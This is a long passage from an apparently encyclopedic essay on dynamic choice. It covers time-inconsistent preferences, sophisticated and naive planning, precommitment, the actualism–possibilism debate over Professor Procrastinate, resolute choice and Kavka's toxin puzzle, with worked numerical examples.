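The agent wants g to be as small as possible but still above ½. Choosing 0.51 gives it 1.69 and choosing 0.501 gives it 1.699, but choosing exactly ½ gives it only 1.5. The agent therefore has no best choice, because for any g above ½ there is a smaller one, still above ½, that gives it more.

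The difficulty arises from the tie on day 3 at g = ½, which the day-1 agent and the day-2 agent would like to break in opposite ways. A rule that favoured day 1 would fix this tree, but Gul and Pesendorfer point out that any rule based only on past consumption leads to similar contradictions. They also show that the difficulty extends beyond this example. If an agent has continuous and increasing utilities and its preferences reverse even when little is at stake, then some decision problems with four or more periods will have no best executable plan for it.

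The lack of a best plan may not matter much in practice. An agent that can choose g only in steps of 0.01 has a best plan, 0.51, and an agent without a best plan can still get as close to 1.7 as it likes. The sudden drop in value at ½ is harder to avoid because it remains whatever the step size, and economists who want to use calculus need values that change smoothly.

### Equilibrium among successive selves

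Peleg and Yaari responded by treating the agent's self at each date as a separate player and looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. In their model, a self's choice may depend on the problems that earlier selves faced and on what they consumed. This restores a solution, but according to Gul and Pesendorfer it often makes behaviour discontinuous.

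Strotz's own solution for an agent that consumes continuously had a different fault. Strotz let the self at each date rearrange its consumption within a very short interval, but held fixed the total that it consumed in that interval. The only feature of the self's weights that affects this choice is how fast they fall at the present, λ′(0), so Strotz concluded that a consistent planner acts like an exponential discounter who applies this rate forever. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, credits Robert Pollak with showing in 1968 that the analysis was defective.

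A self also decides how much to leave for later, and the value of what it leaves depends on its weights for all later dates. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility and nine days to go gives consumption d days away the weight 1/(1 + d). This weight initially falls at a rate of 1 per day, so under Strotz's solution the agent would consume at a rate of about 100% of its remaining stock per day. If the agent takes all its weights into account, the rate is 1 divided by the area under the weights, or 1/ln 10, which is about 43% per day.

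Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, give a definition for continuous time that avoids the mistake. Each self controls consumption for a short time ε and expects all later selves to follow a given rule. The rule is an equilibrium if, as ε shrinks to zero, no self can gain by departing from it. The equilibrium rule matches the plan that is best at the start when the weights are exponential, but generally not otherwise. Ekeland and Lazrak can guarantee only near the final date that such a rule exists. They add that games in which selves move at separate dates often have no equilibrium, because a later self's consumption can jump when the stock it inherits changes slightly.

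If the future has no end, backward induction has no last period to start from, and there can be many equilibria. Suppose an agent has to do a chore that costs it 10, each day of delay adds a cost of 4 incurred the next day, and the agent gives later costs half weight. Doing the chore today costs 10, and putting it off for one, two or three days counts as 7, 9 or 11, so the agent is willing to wait one or two days but not three. If it expects that skipping the chore today would mean waiting three days, it does the chore today. But it could equally well expect to do the chore tomorrow, because skipping it then would mean waiting another three days, or to do it the day after tomorrow for the same reason. All three patterns are equilibria, because no self would depart from any of them.

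Letting the agent choose the equilibrium it likes best does not help. Today it would choose the one in which it does the chore tomorrow, since 7 is the lowest cost. If it could choose again each day, it would always choose to do the chore the next day, and so would never do it.

Ekeland and Lazrak find a similar indeterminacy in a standard model of economic growth over an infinite horizon. When the discount rate is constant, the return on capital must settle at that rate, which determines the economy's long-run stock of capital. With other discount weights, the return can settle anywhere in an interval. The interval shrinks to a point as the weights approach exponential ones, so small departures from exponential discounting change the prediction little.

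### Whether foresight makes people save

People who know that they will overspend later do not always save more now than people who don't foresee it. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, show that the answer depends on how much they dislike uneven consumption. In the paper's model, an agent spends a fixed stock of wealth over a finite life, with any positive weights on later dates. The utility of consuming c is c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), or ln c when θ is 1. The higher θ is, the more the agent dislikes uneven consumption.

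They prove that the sophisticated agent saves at least as large a share of its wealth as the naive one in every period if and only if θ is at least 1. At θ = 1 the shares are equal, as Pollak had found in 1968. Take the agent with $120 for three days, whose weights are 1 today and ½ on each later day:

| θ | Naive agent spends on the first day | Sophisticated agent spends on the first day |
|---|---|---|
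| ½ | $80.00 | $82.76 |
| 1 | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| 2 | $49.71 | $49.27 |

Foresight gives the sophisticated agent a reason to spend now, because it knows that it will spend too much of its savings on the second day and so each dollar saved does less good. It also gives the agent a reason to save, because it knows that it will be short of money on the third day. Groneck and colleagues consider this common explanation incomplete, because the naive agent's spending also responds to the weights and the result concerns the difference between the two agents. The weights do not affect which agent saves more, even if they make an agent put off spending for too long.

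Governments that want people to save could use this result to judge when making people aware of their inconsistency would help. But the result no longer holds once the model includes uncertain wages or borrowing limits. The share of wealth that a later self spends then depends on how much it inherits, so a sophisticated agent can influence that share through how much it leaves, while a naive agent does not try to.

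### The price of precommitment

An agent can sometimes constrain its later choices, as well as predict them, by precommitting. Precommitment adds a branch to the decision tree on which some later option is missing or carries a penalty. The agent then evaluates this branch by backward induction, like any other.

In the 6-or-10 example, let the agent bind itself on day 0 to wait, at a price p that comes out of the reward on day 2. If it stays free, it will take the 6, which is worth 3 on day 0. If it binds itself, it gets 10 − p on day 2, worth (10 − p)/2. It gains by binding itself whenever

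(10 − p)/2 > 3, that is, whenever p < 4.

A sophisticated agent would therefore give up as much as 4 of the 10. A naive agent with the same preferences would give up nothing, because it expects to wait anyway. In the cinema case, the sophisticated agent would sacrifice up to 7 of the 13 in week 1 to be sure of seeing the last film. The agent with the coin would pay up to $10.20, whatever the outcome, to have someone make it gamble after tails. Once the coin had landed tails, it would pay up to $31.20 to get out of the arrangement. Strotz observes that an agent needs to precommit only if it will later regret having done so.

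A penalty can work as well as a ban. If the agent has to pay a fine of 2 for taking the 6 on day 1, it values the early reward at 4 that day and the later one at 5, so it waits and never pays the fine.

Strotz gives many everyday examples of precommitment, from Christmas savings clubs that pay poor interest to joining the army. Strotz's own university salary came in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, at the cost of some interest. Precommitment can also favor spending over saving. Buying on credit, for example, commits a person's later self to paying for a pleasure enjoyed now.

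For Strotz, the puzzle is why people don't bind themselves more often, and the answer is uncertainty about what they will want and what opportunities they will have. Suppose that there is one chance in four of an emergency on day 1, which would make the early reward worth 30 to the agent instead of 6. If the agent stays free, it will take the early reward in any case, and on day 0 this is worth

½ × (¾ × 6 + ¼ × 30) = 6.

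If it binds itself to wait, it gets the 10, worth 5. It would now refuse to bind itself even for free. A fine of 2 does better than either, because the agent will wait on an ordinary day and pay the fine in an emergency, when the early reward is still worth 28. On day 0, this arrangement is worth

½ × (¾ × 10 + ¼ × 28) = 7.25.

Uncertainty is therefore a stronger reason against removing an option than against attaching a fine to it. But an agent that is unsure how strong its later preferences will be cannot easily set the fine at the right size.

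### Paying to remove a temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer argue that a person with stable preferences could pay to remove an option, even though doing so seems to show that the person expects their preferences to change. They describe a consumer who chooses an illiquid asset, which pays out only later, over a liquid one, which the consumer could spend at once. The consumer would have spent the liquid asset.

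On Strotz's account, the consumer changes sides. The earlier self wants low spending at first, and the later self wants high spending. On Gul and Pesendorfer's account, the consumer has the same ranking throughout:

1. hold the illiquid asset and spend little;
2. hold the liquid asset and spend a lot;
3. hold the liquid asset and spend little.

The first and last items involve the same spending, but in the last the consumer has to resist a temptation, and finds this so hard that giving in is better. The two accounts differ in what they assume the consumer ranks. If the consumer ranks only amounts consumed, their preferences reverse. But a consumer who also ranks the options open at the time never abandons a plan, because even at the start they do not want to hold the liquid asset and leave it unspent.

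The behaviour is the same on either account, but its effect on the consumer's welfare differs. If preferences reverse, binding oneself helps the earlier self at the expense of the later one. Strotz thought that respecting the consumer's own wishes lost its meaning in such cases, and suggested that in practice people are good judges of how to divide resources among dates that are all some way off. If preferences are stable, the consumer is better off in every period without the temptation. We could test whether a tax on early spending would help by asking whether the consumer would vote for it when it takes effect.

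Gul and Pesendorfer's earlier theory of self-control, from 2001, also allows the agent to resist. The value of a set of options is

max [U(x) + V(x)] − max V(y),

where x and y each range over the whole set. U measures how good an option is when it is the only one, and V measures how tempting it is. Resisting the most tempting option costs the agent the difference in V. In the 6-or-10 example, let U be 3 for the early reward and 5 for the late one. Suppose first that resisting the early reward costs 1. The agent then waits and ends up with a value of 4, and it would give up part of the late reward to be rid of a temptation that it was going to resist anyway. If resisting costs 3, waiting is worth only 2, so the agent takes the early reward and is left with 3, exactly like Strotz's agent.

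The middle case could in principle distinguish the theories, since a sophisticated agent of Strotz's kind never pays to remove an option it would not choose. But behavior that fits Strotz's theory in a finite set of problems cannot rule out self-control preferences, because Gul and Pesendorfer prove that some self-control preference always predicts exactly the same choices.

### What an observer can infer

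Abandoned plans can't be seen in an agent's actions, so economists look for what O'Donoghue and Rabin call "smoking guns", such as paying to restrict one's own later choices. Even these are open to interpretation. David Laibson has pointed to people's large holdings of houses, pensions and other assets that are hard to sell. Tyson replies that people also buy houses for other reasons, and that pension schemes may be a way for employers and governments to steer people's savings rather than a way for savers to bind themselves.

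Choices among sets of options reveal more, because they can show what an agent expects to choose later. Suppose that on day 0 an agent would rather be bound to the 10 than to the 6, but values a free choice between them no more than being bound to the 6. It evidently expects to take the 6. Siniscalchi shows that one can also recover an agent's expected later preferences this way under uncertainty, and can therefore describe sophistication without treating the agent as several selves.

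An agent that sees no value in binding itself may be right that it will keep its plans, or it may be naive. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that an agent that chooses rationally within each period is sophisticated rather than naive if and only if removing options it will not choose makes no difference to how it values the problem beforehand. To check this, an observer has to see both the agent's early choices among sets of options and its later choices from those sets.

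*Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2023) studies what an observer can learn from seeing only what the agent did in several decision problems. For example, two cafés, the Anchor and the Bell, both serve soup and pasta. On Monday only the Anchor has cake, and on Tuesday only the Bell has it. A customer goes to the Bell on Monday and to the Anchor on Tuesday, and orders soup both times.

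No naive customer with a unique favourite plan each day would do this. On Monday she must have planned to have soup or pasta at the Bell, and preferred that to soup or pasta at the Anchor. On Tuesday it must have been the other way round. These preferences contradict each other, whichever dish she planned to order. A sophisticated customer could well do this, because she knows she would order cake if it were on the menu, and so avoids the café that has it.

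If salad replaces cake in the example, a naive customer might go each day to the café that serves it, intending to eat salad, and then change her mind at the table and order soup. A sophisticated customer would not. If she ordered soup at each café when salad was available, she would also have ordered soup there without it. She would therefore have faced the same choice on both days, between soup at the Anchor and soup at the Bell, and chosen differently.

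Echenique and Tserenjigmid turn the two arguments into general conditions. If the agent never makes the same first choice twice, its behaviour fits the naive model exactly when it shows no contradiction like the one in the cake example, and fits the sophisticated model exactly when it shows none like the one in the salad example. So both models can be tested even when plans can't be observed, and neither is a special case of the other. However, the tests need several observations of the same person with stable preferences, which are easier to get in a laboratory than from a survey.

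With only one observation per person, the available tests are much weaker. In 2021 Blow, Browning and Crawford proposed a test for sophisticated consumers whose weights drop once after the present and then decline at a constant rate. They check whether a consumer's spending satisfies the equations that hold at an optimum. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that spending can satisfy these equations even when no such consumer would choose it. Over three periods, every pattern of positive consumption passes the test if prices fall from each period to the next, by a larger proportion the first time.

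## Whether a plan one would abandon is still an option

A sophisticated agent chooses only among its executable plans. It treats its own later choices as fixed, although it will be free to choose differently when the time comes. Moral philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether planning around your own laziness in this way is realism or an excuse, often using the example of a professor who procrastinates.

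### Three senses of "can"

Suppose a student asks a professor on Monday to review a paper by Friday. If the professor declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else. If she accepts, she could write a full review, a short one or none. Nobody would stop her from writing the full review, but if she decided on Monday to write it, she would abandon that plan by Friday. If she decided to write the short review, she would follow through. As things stand, though, if she accepted, it would only be to get the student out of her office, and she would write nothing.

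| Plan | Value | Is she free to take each step? | Would she take each step if she decided to now? | Would she follow it through as things stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, write a full review | 10 | Yes | No | No |
| Accept, write a short review | 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decline | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accept, write nothing | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each question in the table gives a different sense in which the professor "can" carry out a plan. All four plans are available, but only declining and accepting without writing are executable. The short review is what some philosophers call "securable", which means a decision made now would get her to do it.

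PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics* defines the widest sense exactly. You could possibly do something later if some schedule of intentions, open to you from now on, would lead you to do it. By this test the professor can write the full review, because she could form the intention afresh on Friday, even though she cannot put it in place on Monday.

What someone can do also depends on the date. In *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, Smith (1976) imagines a teacher who promises students a list of paper topics for Wednesday and arrives without one. If people ought to do only what they can, it is hard to say on Wednesday that the teacher ought to hand over the list, although it would have been true earlier in the week. Smith first used the widest sense of "can" but rejected it in 1978 because people "could not make practical use of" instructions to do things that no present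 decision would bring about.

In the decision trees of the earlier sections, the securable plans are usually the same as the executable ones. On Friday, an agent that satisfies separability considers only what lies ahead, so a decision it made on Monday has no influence. The short review is securable only because the professor's decisions have some lasting influence on what she does later. We could add a branch to the tree on which she accepts and decides to write the short review, and the plan would then count as executable. Edward McClennen's defence of resolute choice depends on how much influence such decisions can have.

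### Actualists, possibilists and Portmore

The best-known version of the example, by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986), has no short review. As Chung (2019) retells it in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a certain book. Accepting the invitation and writing the review would be best, and accepting but not writing it would be worst. If the professor accepted, the review would not get written, because the professor would keep putting it off.

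Actualists judge an act by what would in fact follow from it. They conclude that the professor ought to decline, because accepting would lead to no review. Possibilists think the professor ought to accept, because they judge an act by whether it belongs to the best plan the person could carry out, and accepting does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the two sides disagree about which of the things a person can do count as options when we ask what the person ought to do. They can still agree about what the professor is able to do.

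Douglas Portmore takes an intermediate position. In *What Are Our Options?*, he holds that a person's options at a given time are the acts that are "scrupulously securable" at that time. Roughly, an act is scrupulously securable if the person could then form an intention that would bring it about without the help of attitudes the person ought not to have. Suppose that at 2 pm Doug can ensure that he eats a healthy dinner only by convincing himself, against all the evidence, that his life depends on it. Eating a healthy dinner is then not an option for him at 2 pm.

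In Jackson and Pargetter's case, if no decision the professor makes now would last until the review is due, Portmore agrees with the actualists that she should decline. All three views differ in the case with four plans. The possibilist says she should accept and write the full review, worth 10. Portmore says she should accept and write the short one, worth 6. The actualist says she should decline, because declining is worth 4 and accepting would in fact lead to 0.

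The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people from duties because of their own vices. The professor has no duty to help the student merely because she would not help. In a more extreme case, a murderer could refrain from killing anyone today or tomorrow. But if he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow, whereas if he kills one person today, he will kill nobody else. Actualism implies that he should kill someone today.

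Jackson and Pargetter avoid part of this problem by applying the actualist test to whole plans as well as to single acts. They say that Professor Procrastinate ought to decline, and also ought to accept and write. Nobody can do both, but the professor can still avoid doing anything wrong, because if the professor did accept and write, accepting would lead to a review and there would have been no duty to decline. But this means the professor ought to accept and write but ought not to accept, which breaks the rule that someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them. It also leaves the professor with two conflicting instructions when the invitation arrives.

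Possibilism has the opposite problem, because following its advice can lead to the worst outcome. It tells the professor to agree to write the review, no matter how much harm failing to write it would do. Possibilists reply that the professor also has a conditional duty to decline, given that no review will follow. They also say that a friend who knows the professor well should recommend declining if asked for advice. The possibilist Fred Feldman holds that the best advice is sometimes false. For example, if a child always does the opposite of what you say, and lives depend on the child turning right, you should say "left".

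Christopher Woodard presents a case without any moral duty. Smith would benefit most from buying a plane ticket and taking the flight, but is afraid of flying and would not board. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether Smith should buy the ticket. The possibilist Michael Zimmerman replies that boarding is still under Smith's control, so Smith ought to buy it. This reply is consistent with possibilism but seems hard to accept, because buying the ticket would only waste money. Declining to buy it wrongs nobody, so there is no worry about excusing Smith too easily. Most problems in the theory of dynamic choice are like Smith's, and this favours the actualist's advice about the first step whenever no present decision would change the later one.

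Portmore's view leads to the same advice in those cases, but it does not excuse the professor from the short review merely because she doesn't intend to write it. It does still excuse people whose vices are strong enough. If the professor's resolve to write even the short review would fade, she would no longer have to accept. Jacob Ross raises another difficulty. He imagines that kidnappers will corrupt Sally's character through no fault of hers. Nothing she decides now would prevent her from killing at least one person in five years, although she will be able to refrain when the time comes. Portmore's view now implies that she should kill one person then rather than two, but in five years it will imply that she should kill nobody. Its verdict on the same act changes although Sally has learned nothing unexpected, much as a dynamically inconsistent agent's preferences do.

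### Options as decisions

Brian Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, takes a narrower view still, arguing that an agent's options at a given moment are only the decisions the agent can make then. His argument starts with Jane, a hiker who reaches a raging creek. She can ford it, and doing so would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can.

Suppose that getting across is worth 10 to Jane, turning back is worth 4, and being swept away is worth −50. The probabilities in an act's expected utility assume that the agent performs the act. If Jane fords the creek, she gets across, so the probability of being swept away is zero and fording is worth 10. The calculation leaves out the very thing she should worry about. If we evaluate her decision to ford the creek instead, and she is 70% confident of succeeding, the value is

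0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8,

and she should turn back.

Hedden sets three conditions for an option. The agent must be able to do it, must believe that it can, and any other agent with the same beliefs and desires must have the option too. Fording the creek fails the third condition, because Jane could have a double with the same beliefs and desires who was too weak to get across. Decisions meet all three conditions if an agent's beliefs and desires determine which decisions it can make. They would not determine this if a demon would strike Jane down before she could make a certain decision, and Hedden replies that people in that position are under no rational requirements. Hedden also attributes to David Lewis the view that an option is anything the agent is able to do, but Schwarz objects that Lewis counted only what an agent can do "at will".

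The same reasoning applies to the professor. Suppose the short review is not possible, and let q be her confidence that she would stick to a decision to write the full one. Deciding to accept and write is then worth 10q and declining is worth 4, so she should decide to accept and write only if q is above 40%. If she is sure she would fail, she may be unable to decide to write, since on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view nobody can decide to do what they believe they will not do. If the short review is possible and she knows she would stick to a decision to write it, that decision is worth 6, and Hedden's view agrees with Portmore's.

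Hedden denies that this excuses the professor. If weakness of will is irrational, we can criticise her for being unable to control what she does later. If she believes without good evidence that she would put the work off, we can criticise that belief. But if her evidence is good though misleading, and doesn't result from an earlier failing of hers, she may lose the best outcome without being irrational at any point.

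### Predicting one's own choice

An agent has to predict its later choices to plan around them. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that it cannot predict its current choice, because it cannot assign probabilities to acts while it is deciding between them.

One of their arguments concerns betting. On a common view, your probability for an event is the highest price you would pay for a ticket that wins a prize if the event happens, as a share of the prize. Suppose that tea is worth $5 to you and coffee $4.50, so you are about to have tea. Someone offers you a ticket that pays $2 if you have coffee. At a price of $1, you could buy the ticket, have coffee and end up with

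$4.50 + $2 − $1 = $5.50,

which is better than tea. You would buy the ticket at any price below $1.50, which is 75% of the prize. Yet you were not 75% confident that you would have coffee. The price reflects how much the ticket adds to the value of coffee.

Levi also argues that an agent that knows its preferences and is certain it will choose rationally must be certain it will not take the worse option. That option would then no longer be a real possibility, and the agent would have nothing to choose between. Spohn adds that probabilities for one's own acts would be useless. You compare tea and coffee by what you would get from each, and your chance of picking one is not a reason for or against it.

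Wlodek Rabinowicz replies that the bet changes the choice whose probability it is supposed to measure. This makes betting a bad way to measure the probability, but you could still have one. A belief also doesn't disappear because you have no use for it in a decision. James Joyce points out that beliefs about your own present act are unusual because deciding can make them true. A deliberating agent can therefore have evidence about what it will probably do and still be entitled to set that evidence aside.

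Predictions about later choices are less controversial because the agent is not yet making those choices. Nothing the professor decides on Monday will get her to write the full review, so she can estimate her chance of writing it from her record, as a colleague would. The estimate also helps her judge what accepting is worth. Backward induction requires only predictions of this kind, and Levi and Spohn do not object to them.

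The short review is harder to classify. If a decision on Monday would settle what the professor does on Friday, she is in effect choosing on Monday whether to write it. It would be odd for her to decline because she predicts she will not decide to write it, when she could make that decision then. This counts against the simple form of actualism and in favour of Portmore and Hedden, who let her take a later act as given only when no present decision would change it.

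### Rational at each time but not over time

If rationality applies only to present decisions, a series of choices can turn out badly even though none of them is irrational. Hedden illustrates this by adapting Derek Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman. At 20 he is a fervent leftist, but he knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent rightist. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that gives $50,000 of it to the left, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to the right. If he makes both donations, their effects cancel out.

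| | At 60, gives nothing | At 60, gives to the right |
|---|---|---|
| **At 20, gives to the left** | Best for the young man, worst for the old | Third for both |
| **At 20, gives nothing** | Second for both | Worst for the young man, best for the old |

The young nobleman prefers to donate whatever his older self will do, and his older self prefers to donate whatever the young man did. He therefore makes both donations, although at both ages he would prefer making neither to making both. Hedden compares the two selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by betraying the other but both would do better if neither did. Neither self controls both donations, so on Hedden's view neither is irrational. For the same reason, Hedden rejects arguments that a preference must be irrational because it leads to a sure loss over several steps.

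*Rational choice* judges a person's whole pattern of choices instead. The pattern is rational if, in every decision tree, it leads only to outcomes that the person would have been willing to pick with all the tree's outcomes on offer at once. Write C(T*) for the outcomes the person would pick directly, and C*(T) for those they could reach by making their usual choice at each node. For a tree T without chance nodes, the condition is

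C*(T) ⊆ C(T*),

so every outcome the person could reach must be one they would have picked.

Suppose you always take the larger amount when choosing between two amounts of wine, but would choose one glass if you could have none, one or two. At a party, the host offers you a glass and, if you take it, a second. You will end up with none or two, although nothing prevents you from stopping at one. This pattern of choices fails the test, and you can see the fault yourself, because if you foresaw what you would do, you would ask the host to limit you to one glass.

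Even someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples can pass the test if they would accept any of the three when all are on offer. The test assumes a single set of dispositions for the whole tree, so it suits the wine drinker better than the nobleman, whose dispositions at 20 and 60 differ.

A second reply to Hedden is that rational agents should be able to control their later conduct by making decisions. Hedden mentions Bratman and Christine Korsgaard among the philosophers who stress forming intentions and carrying them out. On this view, an agent that makes the best available decision at every moment can still be defective, because its decisions do not last. Hedden can accept that the agent lacks a valuable ability, and perhaps even that the lack is a failure of rationality. But he cannot accept that a sequence of acts is irrational in addition to the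 decisions and abilities behind it. Both sides can therefore give the agent the same advice about what to do now.

How serious the defect is depends on what the selves have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that someone who changes too much to have any lasting aims may be unable to avoid inconsistency. Throughout the evening, the wine drinker wants one glass. The nobleman's two selves agree that making both donations is a waste, but they agree on nothing in politics.

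### Whose preferences count

When the selves disagree, someone who wants to help the agent has to decide which preferences to go by. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers. The oldest controls the income from an estate and cares about all the brothers, though not equally. Each year the oldest brother dies and the next one takes over, with favourites of his own. The current head of the family could set up a trust that his successors cannot revoke, or he could give extra to his favourites while he is in control. The family as a whole has no single set of wishes, and Strotz thinks the same is true of a person whose preferences change over time.

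Precommitment is not a fair solution, because it lets the earlier self impose his preference on the later one. If the young nobleman could bind his older self, he would give to the left and forbid the later gift to the right, rather than choose the compromise in which neither donates. The old man would then get his worst outcome.

Parfit's original story makes it harder to dismiss either side. The young nobleman intends to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He signs a document that will transfer it automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to who he is, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man she married as gone. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit suggests that she might think she made her promise to the young man, and that the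 middle-aged man cannot release her from it.

The earlier self has a weaker claim here than in the addict's case, because it is not clear that convictions held at 20 should outrank those held at 60. The later self may have learned something, and it has to live with the result. Sophisticated choice does not settle which self's convictions should prevail, since it ranks the executable plans by the preferences of whichever self is choosing now.

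## Keeping to a plan because one adopted it

A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. In Edward McClennen's alternative, resolute choice, the agent settles those choices in advance by adopting a plan, without physical restraints, fines or contracts to enforce it. A resolute agent picks the available plan it likes best at the start. At each later node it takes the step the plan prescribes, even if it would have chosen something else had it arrived there without a plan.

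Keeping to a plan because one adopted it violates separability. Two agents with the same tastes can face the same continuation and choose differently because they adopted different plans earlier.

### What resolve gains

Before the toss in the coin example, the agent values the plan to gamble for $420 after tails at 340.2 and the plan to take a sure $300 at 330. Once tails comes up, however, it prefers the $300. A sophisticated agent with nobody to bind it therefore settles for the plan worth 330. A resolute agent gambles after tails and carries out the plan worth 340.2.

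McClennen defends resolve on pragmatic grounds, by comparing how well agents do by their own preferences. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of McClennen's book on the subject, a sophisticated agent pays an entrepreneur a modest fee for something it could have done for itself. Suppose someone offers the agent in the coin example a deal: for $5, whatever the outcome, they will make it gamble after tails. The agent accepts, because the deal is worth 335.2 to it. But the plan it has chosen is dominated, since it ends up with $415 where the resolute agent gets $420, and loses $5 where the resolute agent gets nothing.

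The argument is weaker against a sophisticated agent that has no such offer. Playing safe is not dominated, since it yields $300 in some cases where the gamble yields nothing. The resolute agent does better by the ranking it had before the toss, but after tails it holds a gamble it values at 268.8 when it could have had $300. Which agent does better "by its own standards" therefore depends on whether we use the ranking from before the toss or after it. When the alternative is to pay the entrepreneur, the resolute agent does better by both rankings, with 340.2 against 335.2 before the toss and 268.8 against 263.8 after tails.

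McClennen also considers the reply that resolute choice is impossible because people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out. On this view, an agent that sets out to be resolute ends up choosing naively. If so, the plan to gamble is available but not executable, and nobody can fault the sophisticated agent for passing it over. The pragmatic argument therefore needs an account of how a past decision can motivate an agent that would now prefer something else.

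### Acting against a preference or changing it

Discussions of resolute choice often conflate two accounts of how an agent keeps to a plan. In one, the agent still prefers the $300 after tails but gambles anyway. In the other, it prefers the gamble after tails because it adopted the plan. Gustafsson (2022) rejects both in *Money-Pump Arguments* as part of a defence of expected utility theory.

Gustafsson objects that nothing could justify an agent in acting against its preference if the descriptions of outcomes include everything it cares about, because its preference then already reflects every reason it has. This objection assumes that a preference is a judgement and not merely a disposition to choose.

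In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), David Gauthier argues that the agent still has a reason to keep to the plan if carrying out its commitment leaves it better off than if it had never made one. Gustafsson replies that this comparison matters when the agent adopts the plan, but not at the later node. By then the agent can no longer choose never to have made the commitment, and can only keep it or do something it likes more.

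Both sides judge what the agent does by some standard. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that if the standard is the agent's preferences over outcomes, the case for acting against them fails. If the standard is some more basic desire, a preference can misrepresent it, and the agent has an ordinary reason to ignore the preference. This could explain why someone should resist a passing temptation. It helps less with the coin, because the agent's tastes never change.

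An agent whose preference changes can't be accused of choosing what it likes less. But Gustafsson argues that this change is a form of precommitment. If the agent can start on a plan with or without altering its later preferences, those are two options, and the decision tree should show both. The original tree showed only one. Once the other has its own branch, someone could attach a cost to it, and a high enough cost would leave the agent with its original problem.

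This seems right as a point about classification, but it gives an agent that can change its preferences for free little reason not to do so. Such an agent gets the full 340.2 and avoids the entrepreneur's fee. The objection also doesn't apply to an agent that acts against its preference, since that agent could still take the $300 after tails without penalty.

Gustafsson adds that if an agent has to acquire new preferences to avoid a loss, its old ones look irrational. In the coin example, however, the agent changes only its preference after tails. It keeps the ranking of plans that violates the independence axiom, and acts on it. This does not explain why adopting a plan should make the gamble more attractive. The agent might care about keeping its plans for their own sake, but Gustafsson finds this irrational too, because having made a decision is not in itself a reason to stand by it. Mark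 Machina's theory avoids this problem by letting the lost chance of $420 affect the later preference directly, whether or not the agent adopted a plan.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents a much-discussed test of resolve. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You do not have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will reach your account hours earlier, and you may change your mind once you have it. The contract forbids outside incentives, such as signing away your assets if you fail to drink, and tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or making yourself forget the facts.

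You would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can see now that you will have no reason to drink, which makes it hard to intend to drink. You also cannot plan to form the intention tonight and drop it after midnight, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink. Kavka concludes that intentions resemble beliefs in that you cannot adopt either just because you would be rewarded for having it. Beliefs depend on evidence, and intentions depend on reasons for the act itself.

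Gauthier thinks that a rational person would drink. His argument begins with an example adapted from David Hume, in which two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. Both would gain by harvesting together, but the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he will get nothing out of returning the help. His neighbour will help only if given a sincere assurance that the help will be returned. If the first farmer decides each act by its consequences from then on, he knows that he will not return the help, so he cannot sincerely say that he will, and each farmer harvests alone and does worse.

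Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on a person's life, including the acts it makes possible as well as those it recommends. On this view, an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating leads to it, even when another act would have better consequences from that point on.

Gauthier's test is whether keeping a commitment leaves you better off than if you had made none. Suppose you promise to meet someone tomorrow, forgetting an important interview. You may break the promise if the other person would hardly mind, because you would have done better to promise nothing. Drinking the toxin passes the test, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Carrying out a threat that has failed normally does not pass, since it leaves you worse off than if you had never threatened. Gauthier also considers excusing people from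 any commitment that was irrational to make, but rejects this because it excuses too many. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50. If buyers felt free to withhold payment whenever they had offered too much, sellers would not trust them. Under Gauthier's test the buyer should pay, because the buyer is better off with the object at $100 than without it.

By this comparison, the agent with the coin should take the $300 after tails. Its resolve to gamble has brought it nothing, and without that resolve it would have $300, which it values more than the gamble. But if it would have paid the entrepreneur without that resolve, it should gamble. Gauthier's reason for keeping a commitment covers fewer cases than McClennen's rule.

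Gauthier also asks what you would do if the billionaire let you prove your intention by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into your mouth in the morning. You would surely accept a bad night and a day's illness for a million dollars. You can get the same money without the bad night by making up your mind to drink.

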